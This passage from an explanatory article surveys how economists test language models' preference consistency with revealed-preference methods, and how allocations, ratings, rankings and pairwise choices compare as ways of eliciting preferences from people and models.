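At the first prices, the second basket would have cost 40 × 1 + 20 × 2 = $80. The agent could have bought it and had $20 left for more of both goods, so its choice implies that it prefers the first basket. But at the second prices, the first basket would also have cost $80, so buying the second implies the opposite preference. If more of each good is better, no set of preferences explains both purchases.

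The agent has broken the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the basket the agent chose in purchase *t* and *p<sub>t</sub>* the prices it faced (not a probability here), so that it spent *p<sub>t</sub>* · *x<sub>t</sub>*. The agent reveals that it likes *x<sub>t</sub>* at least as much as *x<sub>s</sub>* if it could have afforded *x<sub>s</sub>* when it chose *x<sub>t</sub>* (*p<sub>t</sub>* · *x<sub>s</sub>* ≤ *p<sub>t</sub>* · *x<sub>t</sub>*), or if a chain of such comparisons leads from *x<sub>t</sub>* to *x<sub>s</sub>*. The axiom requires that *x<sub>t</sub>* then cost at least as much as *x<sub>s</sub>* at the prices the agent faced when it chose *x<sub>s</sub>* (*p<sub>s</sub>* · *x<sub>t</sub>* ≥ *p<sub>s</sub>* · *x<sub>s</sub>*).

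The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this axiom is all there is to check. If a finite set of purchases satisfies it, some sensible utility function explains them all, and if not, none does. In symbols, Afriat's theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy the axiom.
2. There are numbers *u<sub>t</sub>* and *λ<sub>t</sub>* > 0 such that *u<sub>s</sub>* − *u<sub>t</sub>* ≤ *λ<sub>t</sub>* *p<sub>t</sub>* · (*x<sub>s</sub>* − *x<sub>t</sub>*) for every *s* and *t*.
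3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function *U* such that, for every *t*, *U*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) ≥ *U*(*x*) for every basket *x* with *p<sub>t</sub>* · *x* ≤ *p<sub>t</sub>* · *x<sub>t</sub>*.

Here *u<sub>t</sub>* is the utility of a basket and *λ<sub>t</sub>* is the value of an extra dollar. In each round of the example, the other basket was $20 cheaper than the one the agent chose, so the second condition requires *u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub> ≤ −20*λ*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub> ≤ −20*λ*<sub>2</sub>. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −20(*λ*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>), which is impossible.

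Suppose instead that the agent had bought 40 and 30 at the first prices, and 30 and 40 at the second. Each basket would have cost $110 when the agent chose the other, so the two choices don't contradict each other. One utility function that explains both is the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the amounts of the two goods. Squaring this function wouldn't change any choice. So even perfectly consistent choices can only reveal how much of one good an agent would give up for another, not how strongly it wants either.

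The consistency score measures how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest fraction *e* such that the contradictions disappear when the evaluator multiplies every budget by *e* before making the comparisons. With $80 instead of $100, the agent in the first example could only just have afforded the basket it passed over, so neither choice shows a strict preference. With any more than $80, the contradiction returns, so the score is 0.8. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) interprets a score of 0.95 to mean that the consumer might as well have thrown away 5% of the budget.

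A trader could profit from the agent in the example by buying each basket at the prices where it costs $80 and selling it to the agent at the prices where it costs $100. The trader would make $40 on sales of $200. Some economists prefer to measure inconsistency by this kind of profit. One reason, explained in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), is that the consistency score can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Random prices make such ties very unlikely.

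### GPT-3.5's scores

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were the first to give a GPT model this test. They told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker and choose whatever it liked most. In each of 25 tasks it divided 100 points between two goods, with exchange rates that served as prices. For example, a point might be worth $0.80 in one asset and $0.20 in the other. There were four domains:

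- **Risk:** two assets, only one of which would pay out, each with a 50% chance
- **Time:** money today and money in a month
- **Social:** money for the decision maker and money for a stranger
- **Food:** meat and tomatoes

The model went through the 25 tasks 100 times in each domain. The researchers also gave the tasks to a representative sample of 347 Americans, split among three versions of the test. The table gives average consistency scores.

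| Domain | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in every domain. In each domain, between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs had no contradictions. Luck is unlikely to explain this, since 99.9% of simulated agents that chose at random contradicted themselves at least once.

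Random choices still score fairly high, though. The figures Chen and colleagues give for their simulated agents imply an average of about 0.72, so a score of 0.9 is only about two thirds of the way from chance to a perfect score.

The second version changed only how the prompt stated the prices, with 1.25 points returning 1 dollar instead of 1 point returning 0.8 dollars. GPT-3.5's average scores fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, and in the social domain it did no better than random choice. The framing effect was much smaller in people, whose scores fell by about 0.03 on average, compared with 0.15 for GPT-3.5.

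Before the tasks, the researchers tested the model's arithmetic with questions such as what 90 points would return at 1.25 points per dollar, and it made no mistakes in 25 trials of each version. So it seems to have interpreted the restated prices correctly when asked directly, but not to have used them properly when it chose.

In the third version, GPT-3.5 picked from 11 ready-made allocations, ranging from everything on one good to everything on the other. Its scores fell to between 0.780 and 0.908, while people's barely changed. It also chose the extremes much more often than before.

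Other changes made little difference. GPT-3.5 was about as consistent when the researchers made its answers more random, although up to 10% of them were then invalid. Telling it to act as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education didn't change its scores or its estimated preferences. Among people, both varied somewhat with demographic traits.

### Does a consistent model care about the goods?

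An agent can pass the test while ignoring what it is buying. If it always spends 50 points on each of two goods, its purchases are exactly those of an agent that maximizes the product of the two amounts, so it scores 1 whatever the goods are. Consistency shows that some utility function fits the choices, but the agent may only be following a numerical rule.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3.5 was consistent only because its choices were clustered in one place. They calculated the rank correlation between the relative price of the two goods and the relative amounts the model bought. The average correlation ranged from −0.95 to −0.99 across the four domains, so GPT-3.5 reliably bought less of a good when its relative price was higher. The averages for people ranged from −0.67 to −0.83.

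This doesn't rule out equal splits. An agent that always splits its points equally has a correlation of exactly −1, because fifty points buy fewer units of a good when its price rises.

The estimated parameters do rule them out. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with two parameters. One, *α*, is the weight on the first good, and the other, *ρ*, measures how readily the agent switches to whichever good is cheaper. In their formula, the share of the budget that goes to the first good is

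*g* / ((*p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*r*</sup> + *g*), where *r* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) and *g* = (*α*/(1 − *α*))<sup>1/(1 − *ρ*)</sup>.

An agent that always splits its points equally, whatever the prices, has *α* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0. GPT-3.5's *α* was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all four domains, but its *ρ* was between 0.47 and 0.52, with standard errors of at most 0.004.

But these estimates fit another rule that ignores the goods. When *α* and *ρ* are both 0.5, the formula divides the points in proportion to the exchange rates in the prompt. At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent puts 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second. A model could do this by copying the digits and would score 1.

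The social domain shows how little the goods seem to matter. The table gives the points each rule allocates to the decision maker rather than the stranger. The last two rows come from putting the pooled estimates into the formula.

| | A point is worth $0.80 to self, $0.20 to the stranger | A point is worth $0.20 to self, $0.80 to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 |
| In proportion to the rates | 80 | 20 |
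| GPT-3.5 | 83 | 20 |
| People | 90 | 70 |

People kept most of the points even when the stranger could get four times as much from them. GPT-3.5 treated itself and the stranger as almost interchangeable, as it did meat and tomatoes. The estimates for people also varied much more across domains than those for GPT-3.5.

A rule about the numbers seems a likelier explanation for GPT-3.5's allocations than real preferences, because it would be quite a coincidence for one agent to make almost the same trade-off between today and next month, itself and a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. Still, GPT-3.5 may really be impartial between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. Equal weights are also what an agent should have in the risk domain, where both assets are equally likely to pay. The domains also differ slightly. At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula gives 78 points to money today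 and 83 to the model itself, a gap too large to be chance.

An evaluator could test whether a model's consistent allocations reflect its preferences by replacing one of the goods with something worthless and keeping the exchange rates the same. A model that cares about the goods should put all its points on the other good. If it still divides them 80 to 20, its consistency is not evidence of what it values.

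### Why did the scores fall?

Chen and colleagues conjecture that GPT-3.5 may have fallen back on familiar patterns in text. Phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in writing about how to divide things, so the model may choose closer to the middle when a question is unfamiliar. "All or nothing" may likewise be common where a text lists options, which would explain why the model so often picked the first or the last. They leave studying the mechanism to later work.

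The second half of this explanation works well. Suppose one point buys 0.8 units of the first good or 0.2 of the second, and the model spends all 100 points on the second, getting 20 units. When the rates are reversed, it spends everything on the first good and again gets 20 units. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 25 points, so these two answers alone lower the score to 0.25. The score falls because the model switches between the two extremes without regard to price, whereas a model that always picked the first option would be perfectly consistent.

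The first half can't be the full explanation, because a model that always split its points equally would also score 1 under the restated prices. So would a model that divided its points in proportion to the new prices. If a dollar of one payment took 1.25 points and a dollar of the other took 5, this model would put 20 points on the first and 80 on the second, and get $16 of each. Its choices would be consistent because it would always get equal amounts of the two goods.

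GPT-3.5 must therefore have done something less regular, perhaps switching between several rules. The correlation between price and quantity also suggests this. With restated prices, the average correlation ranged from −0.50 to 0.27 across domains. It was positive in the social domain, where the model tended to buy relatively more of a good when it was more expensive.

The two wordings did not reveal the same preference. An evaluator who used only the standard wording would have judged the model's choices almost perfectly rational, while one who used only the restated prices would have judged its choices in the social domain close to random.

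### Newer models

The larger models of 2024 and 2025 passed the standard test almost perfectly. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave 25 risk tasks and 25 social tasks to four models, again with 100 runs each. They tried three formats, in which the model answered one task at a time and could see its earlier answers, picked from 21 options, or answered all 25 tasks in a single reply. Each table cell gives the average score for risk tasks, then for social tasks.

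| Model | One task at a time | 21 options | All tasks in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 1.000, 0.996 | 0.999, 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 0.994 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.902, 0.916 | 0.739, 0.889 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.853, 0.936 | 0.841, 0.756 |

Offering a list of options no longer hurt the two large models but still hurt the two small ones, which suggests that this weakness of GPT-3.5 came from its limited ability. The small models did even worse when they had to answer everything at once, and Qwen's risk score of 0.739 is close to what random choices earned in the earlier experiment. Wang and colleagues' main comparisons don't include restated prices, the change that did the most damage in the social domain, so they don't show whether larger models have overcome that problem too.

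The usual set-up may also make models look more consistent than they are, because a model that can see its earlier answers can repeat whatever rule it used in the first round. People remember their earlier answers too, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a preference lasts beyond one conversation should give each task in a new one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, and that results for language models vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

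An evaluator can also learn little from a model's consistency about how stable its preferences are. Wang and colleagues gave the models 14 personas, such as a mathematician or an elderly person. None of the personas significantly changed any model's consistency score, but in a second set of tasks, which were short economic games, the personas changed the models' decisions in 36% of the comparisons. A model can evidently stay just as consistent across personas while its choices change. According to Andrews, however, Wen (2025) found that expert roles such as "biotechnology expert" made budget choices substantially less consistent, so some personas may reduce consistency.

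Equal splits are still common in newer models. GPT-4o gave away exactly half of its $100 in all 100 runs of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. DeepSeek-V3 always contributed half of its money in a game about funding a public good. But GPT-4o would accept an offer of just $1 from another player, so it doesn't always choose the middle of the range.

Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested favoured equal splits in games of this kind. They interpret this as aversion to inequality, which they estimate is stronger than is typical in experiments with people. The splits shifted when the researchers changed the framing, for example by hiding the social context. This is some evidence against a purely numerical rule, which would give the same answer whether or not the prompt mentioned another person.

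Most of the evidence on 2026 models comes from other kinds of test. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave 15 tasks, including budget tasks, to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Across the 15 tasks, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, but this impartiality almost vanished when they played games. The analysis assumes that a model has a utility function and sometimes makes errors, and then estimates both. It can therefore describe a preference, but a good fit is weaker evidence of consistency than a direct test of the axiom.

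*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested consistency directly, but with menus instead of budgets. Twelve models chose between assets that differed in expected return and risk. They ranked the assets almost without contradiction and reliably rejected any asset that was worse in both respects. The strength of their preferences was less stable. Adding a third asset that was clearly worse than the others, or moving an asset to a different place in the menu, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. A stable ranking is therefore not enough to measure the strength of a model's preferences.

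Models have been less consistent in moral choices. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) compared the consistency of 39 models' choices with that of randomized versions of the same data. Only nine models were more consistent than 90% of their randomized versions, and about four would have been by luck if all the models had chosen at random. The study tested older models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and current ones might well do better.

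### Consistency as a benchmark and a training signal

Andrews proposes using Afriat's theorem to evaluate and train models. A program generates budget problems, the model answers them, and its penalty is 1 minus the consistency score. The agent with contradictory purchases at the start of this section would get a penalty of 0.2. Nobody has to label the right answers, so a developer can generate as many problems as it likes. The theorem also guarantees that a set of answers that passes is compatible with maximizing a utility function, so no further test of the same answers can show otherwise.

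Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch, since a grocery shopper and a pension manager may have different preferences. A batch can also include several descriptions of the same problem, with any contradictions between the answers counted in the penalty. This would probably have revealed GPT-3.5's inconsistency, because a single utility function could hardly have produced its answers to both ways of stating prices.

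Using more than two goods would also help, as Andrews notes. With three or more, an agent's choices can form a longer cycle, like the one from nets to library to dogs and back to nets, even though no two of them contradict each other. Two-good tests can't detect this kind of inconsistency, because with two goods any contradiction shows up in some pair of purchases.

The equal-split objection still applies to this proposal. If a developer trained a model only to reduce this penalty, the model could bring it to zero by dividing every budget equally, regardless of how many goods there were or how the prompt described them. Andrews accepts that a perfectly coherent model could have any utility function, including a terrible one, and proposes using the penalty alongside other training signals.

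In a related experiment, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026, *GARP-EFM*) further trained a model built to forecast sequences of numbers, using artificial purchases that satisfy the axiom instead of penalizing inconsistent choices. Andrews reports that this made the model substantially better at predicting consumers' choices. The experiment tested how well the model predicted other people's choices, so it doesn't show that the same training would give a language model stable preferences of its own.

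Afriat's theorem tests preferences alone. When an agent divides its money among assets that pay off in different circumstances, without being told the probabilities, its allocation also depends on its beliefs. Echenique and Saito (2015) worked out a stricter axiom for this case, which holds exactly when one set of probabilities and one utility function with diminishing returns can explain all the agent's choices. Andrews found no study that had applied it to a language model.

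## How do allocations compare with ratings, rankings and pairwise choices?

Researchers have compared these formats much more directly in people than in language models. They have mostly tested whether people give the same answers on two occasions, and whether the answers predict what people do with their money or time. Quadratic voting predicts behaviour better than ratings, but dividing 100 points among the options gives less repeatable answers than rating each one separately.

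### Votes, ratings and donations

*I can show what I really like* (2021), by Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues, compares quadratic voting with Likert ratings, in which people pick from a short scale of labelled answers such as "no", "neutral" and "yes". In Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), the team describes randomly assigning online workers to one format or the other and asking them which social causes the government should spend money on. The team then entered the workers in a $35 lottery and asked how much of the prize they would give to each of several charities. The votes matched the donations significantly better than the ratings did. Quadratic voting also worked better when people had a medium or large budget of credits than when they had a small one.

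A follow-up experiment tested which part of quadratic voting accounted for its advantage over ratings. In the preliminary results, neither a budget in which every vote used the same number of credits nor quadratic pricing without a credit limit was significantly better than ratings. Either version may still be better, but the results should worry evaluators who ask a model to divide 100 points, because each point uses the same amount of the budget.

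The donation task is a budget allocation, so it may have favoured the format it resembles. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) tested a wider range of behaviour in *Who cares?*. In October 2018 they asked 3,551 Americans about ten policies, such as a higher minimum wage and a wall on the Mexican border. Each person used one of three formats: a seven-point rating, the same rating multiplied by a rating of how important the issue was to them, or quadratic voting with 100 credits.

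Respondents could then promise part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them did two more tasks. In one, they could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. In the other, they learned that a stranger they had given money to had supported immigration and opposed gun control, and they could then take money back.

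For each format, the researchers estimated how much behaviour differed between people with the lowest and highest scores. The table shows how much larger this difference was than with the plain rating, in standard deviations of the behaviour, with standard errors in brackets.

| Behaviour | Rating × importance | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.59 (0.14) |
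| Donation on immigration | 0.19 (0.10) | 0.37 (0.13) |
| Letter about the minimum wage | 0.08 (0.19) | 0.03 (0.24) |
| Letter about abortion | 0.38 (0.17) | 0.68 (0.21) |
| Money taken back, in dollars | 0.39 (0.33) | 0.46 (0.34) |
| Money taken back, as a share | 0.38 (0.33) | 0.98 (0.37) |

Quadratic voting was clearly better than the plain rating on four of the six measures. For gun control, 0.59 standard deviations is about $20. The importance question gave a smaller and less certain improvement, but it is much easier to add to an existing survey.

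The comparison slightly favours quadratic voting. Seven votes for one policy use up 49 of the 100 credits, so only people who cared a great deal reached the top of the voting scale, while many people could share the top rating. A bigger difference between the extremes helps identify the most committed people, but it doesn't show that votes predict everyone else's behaviour better. Cavaillé and colleagues themselves found that quadratic voting increased both signal and noise, leaving the ratio between them about the same.

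### Do people give the same answer twice?

Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, asked people twice how important various attributes were. Some answers were direct ratings, with a separate score for each attribute, and others were point allocations, with a fixed total divided among the attributes. The researchers used each set of answers to choose among simulated alternatives. A person's two sets of ratings led to the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 74% for point allocations. People also preferred giving ratings.

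One reason may be that an error in allocating points to one option also changes the points left for the others. Someone who gives the nets 70 points instead of 60 has to take 10 from the library or the dogs, whereas a careless rating changes only one score.

Repeatable answers can still be wrong, so in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements*, Bottomley and Doyle (2013) had people judge the lengths of lines in bar charts, a task with correct answers. Individuals were more accurate with ratings than with point allocations, but averaging many people's answers made the two formats equally accurate. Averaging one model's repeated allocations would probably help less, because its errors may be similar each time.

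The results for quadratic voting are consistent with these findings. Someone who answers "strongly favour" for every policy on both occasions gives perfectly repeatable ratings, but the ratings don't show which policy that person would give money to. The studies also used different budget rules, since each extra vote for a policy uses more of the budget than the last in quadratic voting, while every point in a point allocation uses the same amount.

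### When choices and prices give opposite orders

Changing the question format can reverse which of two options a person ranks higher. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed this with pairs of bets that had nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

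The researchers had 173 students choose between the bets in six such pairs and rate how strongly they preferred their choice, from 1 to 4. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the reversals.

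The strength ratings did not predict whether students' prices would match their choices. When students had chosen the safer bet, their average rating was 3.10 if their prices later reversed that choice and 3.06 if their prices agreed with it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win, then don't lower it enough to account for the odds. Selling prices for the riskier bets were $3.56 above the average payoff, while prices for the safer bets were 7 cents below it. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

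The reversals were less common when another group named the highest price they would pay, occurring in 51% of the cases where people had chosen the safer bet. They were still common, at 56%, when 14 students played for real money under the BDM method, with careful instructions and several chances to reconsider. The experimenters later interviewed 11 of these students and explained the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how a trader could exploit them, and two refused. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino customers in Las Vegas.

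If a model's prices and choices ranked the same options in opposite orders, averaging more answers might not resolve the conflict. Each format could have its own consistent error, as it seems to in people, and a larger sample would make both estimates more precise without removing those errors.

### Turning choice frequencies into strengths

Mazeika and colleagues infer the strength of a preference from how often a model chooses each option. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". These outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program selects the pairs likely to be most informative.

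They assume that an option's utility varies randomly each time the model answers. The utility of option *x* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*), which makes the chance of choosing *x* over *y*

Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then find the means and variances that best reproduce the model's choices.

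The formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to the noise. If a model picks the nets over the library 84% of the time, the gap could be 1 with a combined noise of 1, or 3 with a combined noise of 3. Comparisons with other options help show which options are noisier, but the overall unit remains arbitrary.

The strengths also depend on the assumed shape of the noise. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. The two gap columns below use different units, so only the ratios within a column are comparable.

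| How often A beats B | Gap with normal noise | Gap with logistic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 6.91 |

An option chosen 99.9% of the time is preferred 5 times as strongly as one chosen 73% of the time if the noise in the model's choices is normal, but 7 times as strongly if it is logistic. Preference strength is also hardest to measure when choices are one-sided. For example, a model that picks A 90% of the time has a 12% chance of picking it 20 times in a row.

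Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with 25% for random choice. But the researchers scored the predictions only on which option the model preferred. Any utilities in the right order would score just as well, even if the distances between them were wrong.

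Their test with gambles gives more evidence about the distances between utilities. They estimated the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. A fit with badly distorted distances would fail this test. For example, suppose the dogs have a utility of 0, the library 0.5 and the nets 1, and the model is indifferent between the library and a coin toss between the nets and the dogs. Cubing every utility keeps the same order, but the library and the coin toss both fall to 0.125, while the average for the nets and dogs stays at 0.5.

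### Exchange rates and indifference points

To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of *N* units of a good with the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two goods have the same *a*, one unit of the first is worth exp((*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>)/*a*) units of the second. By this kind of calculation, one Japanese life is worth about ten American lives to GPT-4o, although its answer to a direct question may be that it favours no country.

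The exchange rate depends exponentially on the utility gap divided by *a*, so small changes in the fit can have large effects. A utility gap of 1.15 and an *a* of 0.5 give an exchange rate of ten, but halving *a* to 0.25 raises it to a hundred. So a model whose choices barely respond to the number of lives can seem to have an extreme bias between countries. The shape of the noise also affects the exchange rate, but the overall scale of utility doesn't, since doubling it doubles both *a* and the gap.

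An evaluator can rely less on the assumed noise by estimating the point at which the model is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and estimated the delayed amount that a model would choose half the time. Under both normal and logistic noise, an indifferent model chooses each option half the time, so the estimate depends much less on which one the evaluator assumes. For the charities, an evaluator could vary the size of the library's grant until the model chose it over a fixed grant for the nets half the time, but each comparison would then take a series of questions.

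### Reading preferences from token scores

When a model has to answer "A" or "B", the scores behind the token probabilities show its preference before it answers. Buchanan and Foster show that sampling an answer from these scores, called logits, is exactly a utility model with logistic noise. The probability of choosing A over B follows the Bradley–Terry formula, using the gap between the two scores divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is.

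The shape of the sampling noise is therefore known, but the person running the model sets its size by choosing the temperature. With a gap of 1, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. If someone halved the temperature, an evaluator who inferred strength from frequencies alone would wrongly conclude that the preference had doubled.

Buchanan and Foster used the scores to measure risk aversion in a July 2026 study of 12 models. Each asset had an expected return *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, both in per cent. Buchanan and Foster assumed an asset's utility was *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²), and that the gap in scores was *κ* times the difference in utility. *β* measures risk aversion, and *κ* measures how strongly the scores respond to utility.

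All 12 models were risk-averse, with estimates of *β* from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one asset has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. The riskier asset has higher utility when *β* is below 0.0064. The estimates therefore imply that Qwen would prefer the riskier asset and Ministral the safer one.

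The estimates of *κ* varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B. If two assets are equally volatile and return 11% and 10%, Gemma should choose the better one about 80% of the time and Llama 51%, once position effects are removed. Gemma may prefer higher returns more strongly, or its scores may be more spread out for every kind of question, and the scores don't show which explanation is right. Because *β* is a ratio, *κ* cancels out of it, so an evaluator can use *β* to compare how two models trade risk against return, but not how strong those preferences are.

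### Position effects in pairwise choices

Buchanan and Foster also offered models two identical assets. Nine of the 12 models put an average of at least 95% of the probability on one letter. This is harmless when the assets are identical, but it distorts the measured strength of preferences between different assets.

Researchers correct for a model's preference for one answer letter by asking each question in both orders and taking half the difference between the two log-odds. Suppose a model is choosing between nets and a library. Its preference for the nets adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing them, and its preference for the letter A adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing A. The log-odds of choosing A are then 4 when the nets are A and 2 when the library is A. Half the difference is 1, which is the preference for the nets.

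Pooling the choices from both orders gives a different answer. The model picks the nets 98% of the time when they are A and 12% of the time when they are B. The average is 55%, which converts to a strength of only 0.2 in log-odds. Mazeika and colleagues pool their counts this way. One could defend pooling by arguing that a preference can't be very strong if swapping two letters reverses the choice, but the pooled figure then measures letter bias and preference together.

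When Buchanan and Foster added a worse third asset, their index rated Gemma the least stable model and Llama 3.1 8B the most stable. The average index values correspond roughly to shifts of 2.7 in Gemma's log-odds and 0.16 in Llama's. But dividing by *κ* converts these shifts to about 1.8 percentage points of expected return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. Llama looked more stable largely because all its score gaps were small.

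To test whether they could recover a known preference, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to have a *β* of 0.0001 and another to have a *β* of 0.0045. On new questions, they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456. These estimates are close to the targets, but neither target is inside the 95% interval that the reported standard errors imply, contrary to what the paper says. The test was also fairly easy, because the training adjusted the same score gaps that the method measures.

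Direct access to a model's scores greatly reduces the number of queries needed. Buchanan and Foster needed 1,360 prompts per open model to estimate risk aversion. For models whose scores weren't available, they asked 800 questions 20 times each, or 16,000 queries per model. All the answers were single tokens, so they don't show what the models would prefer after reasoning.

### Ratings and rankings

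Ratings need far fewer queries, but they produce many ties. In Cavaillé and colleagues' survey, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women, so the ratings hardly separated people who would benefit from those who wouldn't. With quadratic voting, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women.

Averaging a language model's possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, breaks some of its ties. An evaluator without access to the probabilities can estimate the average by sampling repeatedly, but may need many answers. Suppose a model always rates the nets and the library 8 or 9, with averages of 8.7 and 8.6. The evaluator would need about 180 answers for each charity before the gap was twice its standard error. Even then, such a small gap may only reflect how the model chooses between neighbouring numbers.

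Averaging can't fix scale drift between conversations, but including the same reference option in every conversation helps. If the nets get 8 when the reference gets 5, and the dogs get 7 when the reference gets 6, the nets are 3 points above the reference and the dogs are 1 point above it. This works if the whole scale shifts up or down by the same amount. If the scale also stretches, the evaluator needs a second reference option to measure the stretch. Rating everything in one prompt avoids drift between conversations, but the order of the list can then affect the scores.

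A model can give a full ranking in one answer, and a ranking of 24 options implies a winner in all 276 pairs. But a ranking gives only the order, so an evaluator who wants to know how far apart the options are has to assume the distances. A common method, the Borda count, gives five points to the first of five choices, four to the second and so on. It treats every step as equal, whether the model narrowly preferred its first choice or cared only about that one.

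### One city budget, four ballots

Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, gave models several formats for the same options. They started with an experiment in which 180 students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs in Zurich. The 24 projects covered every combination of four districts, three categories and two costs. The researchers then created 180 simulated voters with each of two models that are now about three years old, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B. There were four ballots:

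- approve any number of projects
- approve exactly five
- rank five
- divide 10 points

They added up the votes on each ballot to rank all 24 projects and compared the rankings using Kendall's *τ*. This measure is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Comparison | People | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
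| Average agreement between ballots | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the human ranking | – | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| The same, with personas | – | 0.54 | 0.12 |

If there are no ties, the averages in the top row mean that two ballots ordered about 90% of pairs the same way for people, 86% for GPT-4 and 73% for LLaMA-2. Random variation probably doesn't explain LLaMA-2's low figure. When Yang and colleagues kept the ballot the same but changed the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, both models' rankings scored above 0.8 for agreement with the originals.

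Among people, the ranked ballot agreed most closely with the other ballot types. For GPT-4, the 10-point ballot agreed most closely, while for LLaMA-2, the ranked ballot agreed least. Yang and colleagues suggest that points may suit models better than rankings, but only GPT-4 followed the instructions. LLaMA-2 often gave out more than 10 points, so the researchers had to rescale its ballots. The comparison also used only the final order of the projects, so it doesn't show whether a model valued a project with four points twice as much as one with two.

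Agreement between ballots doesn't mean that simulated voters resemble real ones. Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, perhaps because of a stereotype about students. Personas describing each student's stated interests made GPT-4's individual votes more similar to the students' votes. The number of projects chosen by both a student and the matching GPT-4 voter, divided by the number chosen by either, rose from an average of 0.18 to 0.30. Two random ballots of five projects would score about 0.13.

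List order had a large effect on LLaMA-2. When the researchers reversed the list, *τ* between the model's old and new rankings was −0.2, meaning they disagreed on more pairs of projects than they agreed on. Reversing the list affected GPT-4 less, but reversing only the project numbers moved some of its least popular projects towards the top. Neither model simply favoured the projects at the start of the list. Individual voters still gave convincing reasons for their choices, so reading the explanations wouldn't have exposed the problem. The human experiment didn't vary the order, so it can't show whether order would have affected people less.

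### The missing comparison

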